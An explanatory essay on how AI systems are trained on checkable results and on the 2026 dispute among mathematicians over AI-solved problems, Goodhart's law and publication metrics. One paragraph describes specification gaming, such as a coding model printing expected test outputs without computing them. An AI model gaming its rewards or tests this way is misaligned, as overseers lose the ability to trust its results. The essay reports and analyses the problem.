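# AI systems trained on checkable results and the aims of research communities

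## How checkable results became the target of AI research systems

AI companies increasingly train and judge their systems on *verifiable results*, which a machine can check for correctness using a fixed procedure. Examples are a proof that a computer accepts, a program that passes its tests, and a numerical record that beats the previous one. Research communities want these results too, but they also want to understand why a result holds, choose problems worth the effort, and train new researchers, none of which a machine checks.

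In mathematics, the difference between AI companies' goals and researchers' aims became a public dispute in 2026, when AI systems started to settle famous open problems. Some mathematicians think the companies' goals and their own have diverged sharply. Others think mathematics was already rewarding the wrong thing before the companies arrived. Still others think solving problems is worthwhile for its own sake and that understanding can come later. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the systems are trained.

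### Training on verifiable rewards

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and sampling one. The model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers first fit the parameters to a huge body of human writing, then train the model further on tasks. When a program rather than a person marks the answers, they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

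*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing such tasks automatically, describes the training procedure. The training set consists of pairs (Q, V), where Q is a question and V is a verifier for it. In each round, the model receives a question and writes several candidate answers. The verifier gives each answer aᵢ a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. (Developers sometimes add a reward for using the required format.) The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make answers with reward 1 more probable and answers with reward 0 less probable. It repeats this many times with other questions.

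Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even, and the model writes four attempts:

- Write m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even. Reward 1.
- Check 2 + 4, 6 + 8 and 10 + 12, and conclude that the pattern holds. Reward 0.
- Write m = 2a and n = 2a. Then m + n = 4a, which is even. Reward 0, since this covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.
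- Cite the theorem in the checker's library which already states that sums of even numbers are even. Reward 1.

Many training programs compare each reward with the group's average, here one half. The calculation and the library citation scored above the average, so training makes both more likely and makes the spot checks and the faulty algebra less likely. If all four attempts had passed or all four had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the round would have changed nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model gets right some but not all of the time.

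The developers needed only a question and a way to recognise a good answer, not a proof, so they can run the same loop on problems that no one at the company could solve. But the calculation and the citation both earned a reward of 1, although a teacher would care that only the calculation shows where the evenness comes from, a shared factor of 2.

Mathematics suits training on checkable results unusually well. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group drafted after a conference in the Netherlands and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, explains that a program can check a formal proof without human oversight. A company can therefore generate and check vast numbers of problems and obtain "an effectively unlimited source of feedback". Programming suits the method nearly as well, because a test suite can run code on chosen inputs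 and compare the outputs with the right answers, although it covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. A research proposal or a historical argument has no such checker, so someone has to read it, which takes time, and a second reader may disagree.

The working group adds that developers often count on skill at theorem proving carrying over to general reasoning. If they are right, a company has good reason to train on mathematics even if nobody there cares about the theorems.

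### What a proof assistant certifies

In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, recalls the definition of proof that underlies machine checking. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which every entry is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". A machine can apply this definition line by line, but working mathematicians do not follow it. Their published proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and Nesterov knows of nobody who ever tried to submit an article with proofs strictly in Hilbert's system.

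A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Lean is the most important one in the events of 2026. A person or an AI system first has to translate the statement and its proof into Lean's language, which is called formalisation. If Lean accepts the file, the final statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. For a long proof, this is a stronger assurance than most human readers could give.

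Checking a formal proof verifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematicians intended. According to the Leiden group, the difficulty of formal work lies in this translation. Even a small detail can change the meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem containing a minus sign may not mean what a casual reader thinks it does.

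Lean's acceptance of a proof also does not show whether the result is new, credits earlier work, or matters, or whether a reader will understand why it is true. The Leiden group describes proof as valuable both for making a conclusion certain and for helping people understand the reasons for it. Lean secures only the certainty. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, observes that trust is moving from referees, the experts who review papers for journals, to the Lean compiler. Referees also judged, though unevenly, depth and attribution, which a compiler does not assess.

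### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something people measure and pursue in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Exam marks are a proxy for knowledge, and citation counts for influence. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, apply the word to their own work in a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao of UCLA, posted on his blog. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

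Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimise for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary targets in the 1970s. Exam marks, for example, are a fair guide to what pupils know as long as teachers teach the subject. If a school's funding depends on the marks, teachers have a reason to drill old papers instead. Marks rise, but employers can infer less from a given mark, because the link between marks and knowledge depended on how pupils earned them.

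For generations, hardly anyone could settle a famous conjecture in mathematics without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. If a machine reaches solutions by a different route, those solutions may or may not still be good evidence of new ideas.

Tao raised the danger at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, in the lecture behind *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI tools are "particularly vulnerable" to Goodhart's law, partly because of the companies' financial incentives. He describes several stages in the life of a piece of mathematics: generating the proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it, and absorbing it into what later generations learn. He observes that AI is already strong at generation and is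 improving fast at verification, but that the later stages still need people. The same paper suggests that proof came to stand for the whole of mathematics because it was the only method of checking an intuition that worked at scale, though it was plausibly never what made mathematics valuable.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, presents Tao's warning as a hypothesis that, if capabilities keep growing, optimising for achievements that make good benchmarks may separate the goals of mathematics from one another. Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies. If the task is to factor a large number, for example, multiplying the factors back together checks everything anybody wanted, so optimisation cannot separate the measure from the goal.

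### Three places where misalignment can lie

Misalignment is a gap between what is pursued and what is wanted. People in this dispute apply the word to models, companies and research communities, and it is easy to switch between these uses partway through an argument.

A model is misaligned when its training favours something other than what its designers intended. If a slip in the even-numbers task had restricted m and n to multiples of 4, a proof of that weaker statement would have earned the full reward. Similarly, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without doing the computation. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the answer satisfies the literal terms of the task but misses its purpose. The remedy, where one exists, is the technical work of writing better statements and tests.

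A company's goals can differ from a research community's even when the model does what its designers wanted. The Leiden group complains that AI developers use mathematics to advertise commercial products and announce results on a commercial schedule, before mathematicians can evaluate them. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn describes a "mismatch of values", writing that academic mathematics values understanding more than answers, though answers can be useful. The companies describe their aims differently. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes its results will "enable further progress in mathematics", and it defends testing its unreleased models on mathematics as a way to build better tools for science. Those two aims are compatible in principle, but evidence is needed to determine how far they conflict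 in practice.

Research communities can also reward one thing while aiming at another. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes, announced in 2000, offer $1 million for solving each of seven problems, but nothing comparable for the clearest explanation of one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the events of that September, describes a less formal case. The mathematician Xiaoyu He reports that he and dozens of colleagues have given AI systems some version of the instruction "Solve as many Erdős problems as you can, never give up". (Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of open questions.) The mathematicians chose to give this instruction, which the essay equates with the training reward, now stated by the user instead of the trainer.

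Who could close the gap between checkable results and a research community's aims depends on where it arises. Flawless formal statements would stop a model from exploiting loopholes, but they would not change a company's publicity plans or a university's hiring criteria.

### The events of 2026

In Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), Marianne Freiberger dates the change to about the middle of May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model had produced the mathematics in a single attempt. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement beats n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent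 approaches 1 as n grows. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, simplified and checked by hand, that some arrangements reach n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε above zero. The new construction uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, whereas the grid comes from a single simple one. Alon and colleagues calculate an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for their version, which is enough because any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

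The Leiden Declaration followed on 2 June. More results came over the summer, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites sources for two of the major public announcements. A news article of 22 July covered a tiny social media post announcing that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, is false. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August.

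On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down by developing a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company used 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model. OpenAI's chronology, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), begins on 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems and set out to evaluate the new model on all the open ones. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and formalising and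 checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

A dispute over credit began the same day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of both companies' AI tools, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts the pair had entered into the company's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

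The 25 Fields medallists issued their declaration three days later, on 11 September, arguing that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). On 17 September, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had contributed to the unit distance paper, published his reasons for not signing. Tension was high in mathematics departments. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz describes a talk at Berkeley on 10 September at which Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told some 150 students and staff that their profession might cease to exist. The audience interrupted him on every slide.

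OpenAI released 722 more papers on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had sorted them into 372 groups and given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Each result took far less effort than Navier–Stokes had. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) notes that most of the papers came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean formalisations, and the company promised to release more as it obtained them.

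## The view that company goals and mathematicians' goals are severely misaligned

The 25 Fields medallists drew up their declaration in about a week. Tao introduced it on his blog and regretted that they had not consulted more widely, but they thought the matter too urgent to wait. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to the companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark, which they consider harmful to mathematics and mathematicians.

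### The argument of the declaration

The medallists wrote in continuous prose, but their central argument has five steps:

1. Famous problems have served as landmarks, against which mathematicians could measure how far their understanding of a subject had improved.
2. Solving one of these problems used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods".
3. Solving problems is therefore a tool for reaching conceptual understanding, and a proxy for it.
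4. AI systems can now produce solutions directly, so a solution no longer guarantees that anybody has gained the insight.
5. Producing "true/false" statements in bulk, faster and faster, could then "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

The medallists leave step 4 mostly implicit, but it can hold even if AI proofs contain ideas. Cohn, who shares their worry, grants that a messy AI proof may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas".

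Step 2 is a little too strong, because long before language models existed, a famous problem was solved without bringing the hoped-for insight. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof because they could not learn from it why the theorem was true. The argument still works if solutions nearly always brought new insight.

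Step 3 has a bigger gap. Steps 1 and 2 show that solutions were good evidence of understanding, but not that understanding was what mathematicians wanted. Someone who cares about the problems for their own sake could accept both steps and reject step 3. The argument therefore needs a separate reason for putting understanding first.

### Why understanding might come first

The best-known case for this view is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, a Fields medallist, was replying to the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted to separate speculation from rigorous proof and give credit for each. He thought they had misjudged what mathematicians accomplish. He argued that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems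 and proofs".

He gives the example of people new to computers, who sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. They wanted to understand something about primes, and had mistaken answers for understanding.

Thurston illustrates mathematical understanding with the derivative of a function, which one can think of as the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed, the best linear approximation near a point, or a set of rules for manipulating symbols. A mathematician who can move between these ways of thinking can do more than one who has only the formal definition. But Thurston observes that the differences between them start to disappear once someone translates them into precise formal language, the kind proof assistants use. He called formalisation a "very worthwhile project", but he thought that proofs people can understand and check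 mattered most.

Cohn also makes the practical argument that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated. People who lack the relevant understanding tend to ask the wrong question, so a correct answer may not help them. If Cohn is right, a service that supplies answers without explanations would disappoint even customers who care only about answers.

Cohn describes a list of open problems as an invitation, though outsiders may take it as a request for help. Whoever accepts it benefits from the community's guidance, and in return helps others understand the solution and poses new problems where possible. Maryna Viazovska, one of the 25 medallists, won her medal for solving a problem that Cohn had tried to solve for many years. Cohn counts this as a gain for everyone because her solution opened up lines of work that others could join, whereas he considers an impenetrable solution "barely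 progress at all".

Thurston's essay is quoted so widely that readers can mistake it for the settled opinion of mathematicians. *As Thurston Says*, a study of the essay's reception, contrasts it with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of digital technology suggests a very different picture of mathematical practice. Many mathematicians believe that understanding comes first, but this is a value judgment, and the first two steps of the medallists' argument cannot prove it to those who don't share it.

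### How correct theorems emptied a field

Thurston had also seen something like step 5 happen, and he had caused it. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising one another not to enter the field. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, although many interesting and probably approachable questions remained.

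He blamed his papers for assuming background that few readers had, which made the key proofs hard to learn. He also blamed his assumption that people in the field wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

Thurston behaved differently in his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He mailed notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people, explained the background at length, and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. Other people found their own proofs of his main theorem, and some of those proofs led to new mathematics. He thought he had avoided both keeping the discovery to himself and presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners".

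This is one man's recollection of two fields, and foliation theory may have declined for other reasons too. But it offers a mechanism for step 5 and suggests that the harm doesn't depend on step 4. Thurston's theorems were full of new ideas, but people left the field anyway because the results came quickly, were hard to learn from, and seemed to leave little for anyone else to do. AI proofs could have the same effect even if they are rich in insight. However, part of the problem was that mathematicians gave far more credit for proving theorems than for explaining them, and AI companies didn't cause that.

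### Haste, credit and students

The medallists also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written up the proof properly, isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work. These complaints would stand even if the argument about proxies failed.

Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, blames the misalignment on competition for investors. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), he describes "a competition to the death" in which the main laboratories use mathematics to attract money. Harris is inferring the companies' motives from outside. OpenAI's own chronology of its Navier–Stokes proof, which starts with rumours that others had succeeded, is stronger evidence of a race.

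The medallists say that missing citations raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". A model trained on a vast body of published work may use a mathematician's idea without citing the source. The mathematician then loses credit, which academic jobs depend on. Companies could largely address the complaints about haste and credit by publishing later and searching the literature more thoroughly, without giving up on solving problems.

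Supervisors often suggest a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills, whether or not anyone urgently needs the answer. If a model solves the problem first, the student loses the chance of a new result and perhaps the reason to struggle with it. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a student who came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement to talk about the result and said "I really need some therapy". Another student had lost all desire to put in effort now that models "can do everything with just a prompt". These two conversations at Berkeley show that some students are discouraged, but they don't show how common this is.

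The medallists also fear for what they call the "human transmission chain". A new idea normally passes through years of talks, discussions and simplifications until it reaches a textbook that a student can follow. Decades or centuries later, a few such ideas become tools that everybody uses. This process needs willing people, and the medallists write that without them, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive".

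The chain can break without any AI, as Cohn illustrates with Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Cohn writes that, even assuming the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully.

### The Leiden Declaration's diagnosis

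The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, through a slower process. About 60 people from 10 countries, including historians, philosophers and people with experience in industry, attended the conference in September 2025. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the text and taking comments. The declaration lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

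| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and also show why a conclusion is true | AI systems produce plausible arguments that may be wrong and are hard to tell from proofs |
| Named authors take credit and responsibility for results | Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Institutions may reward AI use for its own sake, which disadvantages researchers who lack access or refuse it |
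| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies publicise results before experts can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians direct their own research, and develop judgement by doing so | Questions may gain priority because they suit automation |

The threat to the choice of questions matters most to the dispute over checkable results. The working group fears that researchers will come to favour questions for their "amenability to automated mathematics" over experts' judgement of their deeper significance. This could happen without anyone ordering it, because universities are short of money and technology companies can offer funding, computing power and jobs. Mathematicians who want these have a reason to work on what the companies' systems do well, and hiring committees may start to expect it. For example, a doctoral student might try to improve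 a numerical bound rather than search for the right definition of a new kind of object, because a machine can check the bound but can't certify that a definition is the right one.

If researchers choose questions because they suit AI models, that is a Goodhart effect in the research community itself, so more accurate models would not remove it. They might make it worse by increasing the rewards for choosing such questions. The working group describes this as a risk and does not measure how far the choice of problems has already shifted.

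The warning about plausible but faulty proofs has held up less well, and the case for misalignment no longer rests mainly on AI getting mathematics wrong. The group was writing about the technology of May 2026 when it urged policymakers not to "believe the hype". By September, OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof that passed verification in Lean, and the medallists began by conceding that AI could do the work.

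### Who holds the view, and how far they agree

The 25 medallists received their prizes between 1978 (Pierre Deligne) and 2026 (Yu Deng). The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page had 4,440 names at some point after the medallists published their text, since one signatory quotes the medallists' text in a comment. Together with the more than 7,000 signatures on that text, this shows wide support, but neither list counts the people who disagree.

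The signatories agree much more on the aim of mathematical research than on what to do about AI. Peter Scholze of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, who signed the medallists' text, had already welcomed the Leiden text. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he says the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding". Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, sees "fantastic possibilities" there for AI as a research assistant if it is used honestly, but calls most of what is going on "a total mess".

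Tao's public position has changed the most. He was optimistic about AI in mathematics for years, and in late May he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Harris praised his generosity to the field but described the reliance on him as "not healthy". Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that by 9 September Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement". Tao wrote that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". Yet he hasn't cut his ties to the AI industry. When he posted Ben Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) a week later, he explained that he supported it but was ineligible to sign because of his industry collaborations.

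Others who hold this view want mathematicians to stop working with AI companies altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), launched in the same week as the medallists' declaration, exists to protect mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Its members promise not to publish text written by AI models. According to the association's *Members* page, they also promise not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity. Tao's collaborations would probably break this rule. Members may also pledge to do their research without AI, and 654 of the 1,008 members had done so by 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). After the release of 722 papers that month, the association urged mathematicians in its *Statements* (2026) to "discontinue their work with OpenAI".

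The Association for Human Mathematics and the medallists disagree about where the harm comes from. The association holds that AI tools themselves pose "a fundamental threat" to mathematical understanding, because expertise grows out of writing and careful thinking, and automation removes the need for both. If so, even a company with the best intentions would do damage. The medallists think AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. In that case, better decisions by the companies could fix much of the problem.

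### What opponents deny

Opponents dispute different steps of the argument. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects step 3 because, he says, for many mathematicians, including himself, solving problems is more than a proxy.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but doubts that machine proofs endanger it. In his response in Proofs and Prompts, he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so he sees building on formally verified machine proofs as an extension of normal practice.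 He adds that truths can be worth having even when nobody understands them.

The classification is good evidence that mathematicians can accept results no single person understands. But people wrote its proof over several decades, and each part had an author who understood it when it was new. A machine proof may have no such person even at the start, so the precedent addresses only some of the medallists' concerns.

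M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but is unimpressed by their complaint that companies and mathematicians have different goals. He replies, "Well, of course", since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are corporations with commercial objectives and nobody had particular reason to expect them to share academic aims. He thinks the declaration makes mathematicians look naive, particularly after prominent figures such as Tao spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI.

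Mathematicians have little reason to be surprised that companies don't share their goals, but they can still object to any harm the companies do, just as a fishing village can object to a chemical plant polluting its river. The companies also don't present themselves as indifferent to mathematics. OpenAI has said it hopes to help the subject, and mathematicians can reasonably hold it to that.

Doğan's other criticism is harder for the medallists to answer. Universities and journals rewarded the number of papers long before AI companies became interested in theorems, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming so efficient at producing what mathematicians had chosen to reward.

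## The view that research communities had already put the proxy in place of the goal

Other mathematicians share Doğan's complaint about rewards. They mostly agree with the medallists that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. But they think universities, journals and mathematicians themselves were already rewarding something else, and that AI companies have supplied what the profession was asking for.

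### Where the critics locate the fault

Doğan blames institutions in his response in Proofs and Prompts. He points out that young mathematicians hear the motto "publish or perish" long before their careers begin. Committees then judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He thinks the 25 medallists wasted a chance to use their standing to press for a different reward system.

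In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), Marcus Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, blames what mathematicians value. He argues that the community has always cared most about who proves a new theorem first, and much less about nicer proofs of known results. Mathematicians can get a job for a new proof but only applause for a good explanation, he says, and hardly anyone applies for a grant to make an existing proof easier to understand. He asks readers whether they are more likely to lose sleep over a rival who may reach "their" result first or a colleague who can't follow their arguments.

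An eminent mathematician told Zibrowius about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction that had come from an AI model, because anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer. A speaker was privately pleased to have given an "utterly incomprehensible" talk, though Zibrowius calls this an extreme case. He also describes a 2012 panel discussion at Stanford where a young audience member asked how mathematics could become more like music, where presenters matter as much as composers.

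Zibrowius also cites the Leiden Declaration, which lists attributing results to named authors among the values of mathematics. He takes this to mean that only being first matters. That reading goes too far, because naming authors also shows who is responsible for mistakes, and the same list includes proofs that show why a conclusion is true. His point about jobs and grants is better, but rewards are an unreliable guide to values. A hiring committee may care about understanding and still count theorems, because it can compare theorems more fairly than understanding.

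David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, explains the system in roughly this way in *The fall of the theorem economy*, written before AI had solved any of the Millennium problems. He describes an unwritten "honor code" under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He illustrates it with the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." According to Bessis, mathematicians complain about this attitude in private and respect it in public. Even Thurston, late in life, explained his frankness in an online discussion by saying he had "no cause to fear how I will be judged". A mathematics professor who commented on the essay did not recognise the code among colleagues, but wondered whether it might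 exist among people who pursue age-old conjectures.

Bessis uses his own career as an example. He thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. His reputation came from a different paper, in which he used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He also announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote up the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". The reward for being first discouraged an explanation even though no AI was involved.

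Yet Bessis also defends the code. It made careers less dependent on favouritism, since a theorem is true no matter who proves it. It also worked because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing new concepts. On this account, the proxy was sound until AI came along, although it already had a weakness that nobody had exploited.

Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), thinks mathematics had put a proxy in place of its goal before AI arrived. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work. In his view the product is human understanding, which includes the judgement needed to choose good definitions and questions. Grants and publication counts reward the residue, and nothing directly rewards understanding. He writes that AI has "called the bluff" because it can mass-produce the residue.

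Collas finds some support in economics. He cites a review by Salter and Martin, who sorted the benefits of publicly funded research into six channels. Published knowledge was only one of them, and others included trained people, networks and the capacity to solve problems. A funder who counts papers therefore misses much of what the money buys. The money still pays for some of this uncounted work, since a mathematician's university salary also covers hours spent in seminars and on refereeing.

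Bessis thinks the proxy worked until AI arrived, while Collas thinks people had mistaken it for the goal long before. The history of other research measures helps in judging between these views.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975 Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to control something. A year later the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave a broader warning, which *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) quotes at its head. Campbell thought that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

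The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article about auditing in British universities, so the popular form of the law was about academic life from the start. Writers often credit her wording to Goodhart, and *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), a report for two international mathematical bodies, does the same.

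Goodhart and Strathern describe a measure that stops being informative. A committee that notices this can look at something else, and the research may be as good as ever. Campbell describes a worse problem, in which measuring an activity makes the activity itself deteriorate. Some of the evidence about research supports only Goodhart and Strathern's milder claim.

### Counting papers and citations

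Committees use the number of papers as a sign of productivity and citations as a sign of influence. In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) analysed more than 120 million papers and found that researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 published 4.05.

Part of the increase comes from how people divide up the work. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. The average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014, counting only papers with at least five references. Each author usually gets credit for the whole paper, so four people who write one paper each can all list four if they sign each other's papers, without anyone having done more research.

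Citation counts also have problems. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014, and one paper from 2013 contained more than 250 such citations. Fire and Guestrin also found a correlation of 0.48 between the length of a paper's reference list and the number of citations it received. The number of papers that nobody cited within five years rose sharply, although their share of all papers fell.

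Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law explains these trends, but the trends alone can't establish that. Researchers have good reasons to collaborate more, and the study had no independent measure of how good the papers were. Fire and Guestrin also cite more direct evidence from a survey by Fong and Wilhite, who collected over 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines and found that people often add undeserving colleagues to papers and grant proposals. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating the metrics, but some said it was "just the way the game is played", and many felt pressure to join in.

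Citation rankings are especially easy to distort in mathematics. In November 2023 the analytics company Clarivate left the field out of its annual list of highly cited researchers. Karandikar (2026), in *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics*, quotes the company's explanation that mathematicians publish and cite so little that small increases skew the picture, which makes the field "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards". *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025) mentions a 2024 report by Catanzaro about groups that seemed to be publishing many weak papers and citing one another's work to raise their universities in the rankings.

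But mathematicians had objected to these measures for years. In 2009, a committee of the International Mathematical Union (IMU) and two other societies warned against relying on citation statistics. In *Nefarious Numbers*, Arnold and Fowler (2010) attacked the impact factor, which rates a journal by how often people cite its recent articles. Editors can raise it by publishing review articles full of references to their own journal. It also suits mathematics badly, because it counts only citations from the first two years, and about 90% of citations in mathematics come later. The IMU's executive committee has since endorsed the recommendations in *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025). This evidence supports Doğan, who blames institutions, more than Zibrowius, who blames what mathematicians value.

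### The h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to sum up a career in one number. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 50, 10, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because three papers have at least three citations. One famous paper can't raise the index much, and neither can many uncited papers.

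People can fake an h-index. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes an experiment in which the authors invented a researcher and used fake papers to add citations to their own profiles. They concluded that anybody could do the same. The h-index can also fail when nobody is cheating.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, checked whether the h-index still agreed with scientists' judgement of one another. They ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics by h-index, and again by number of awards, such as Nobel Prizes and academy memberships. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs of researchers that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.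 It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average τ across all the fields and two citation databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

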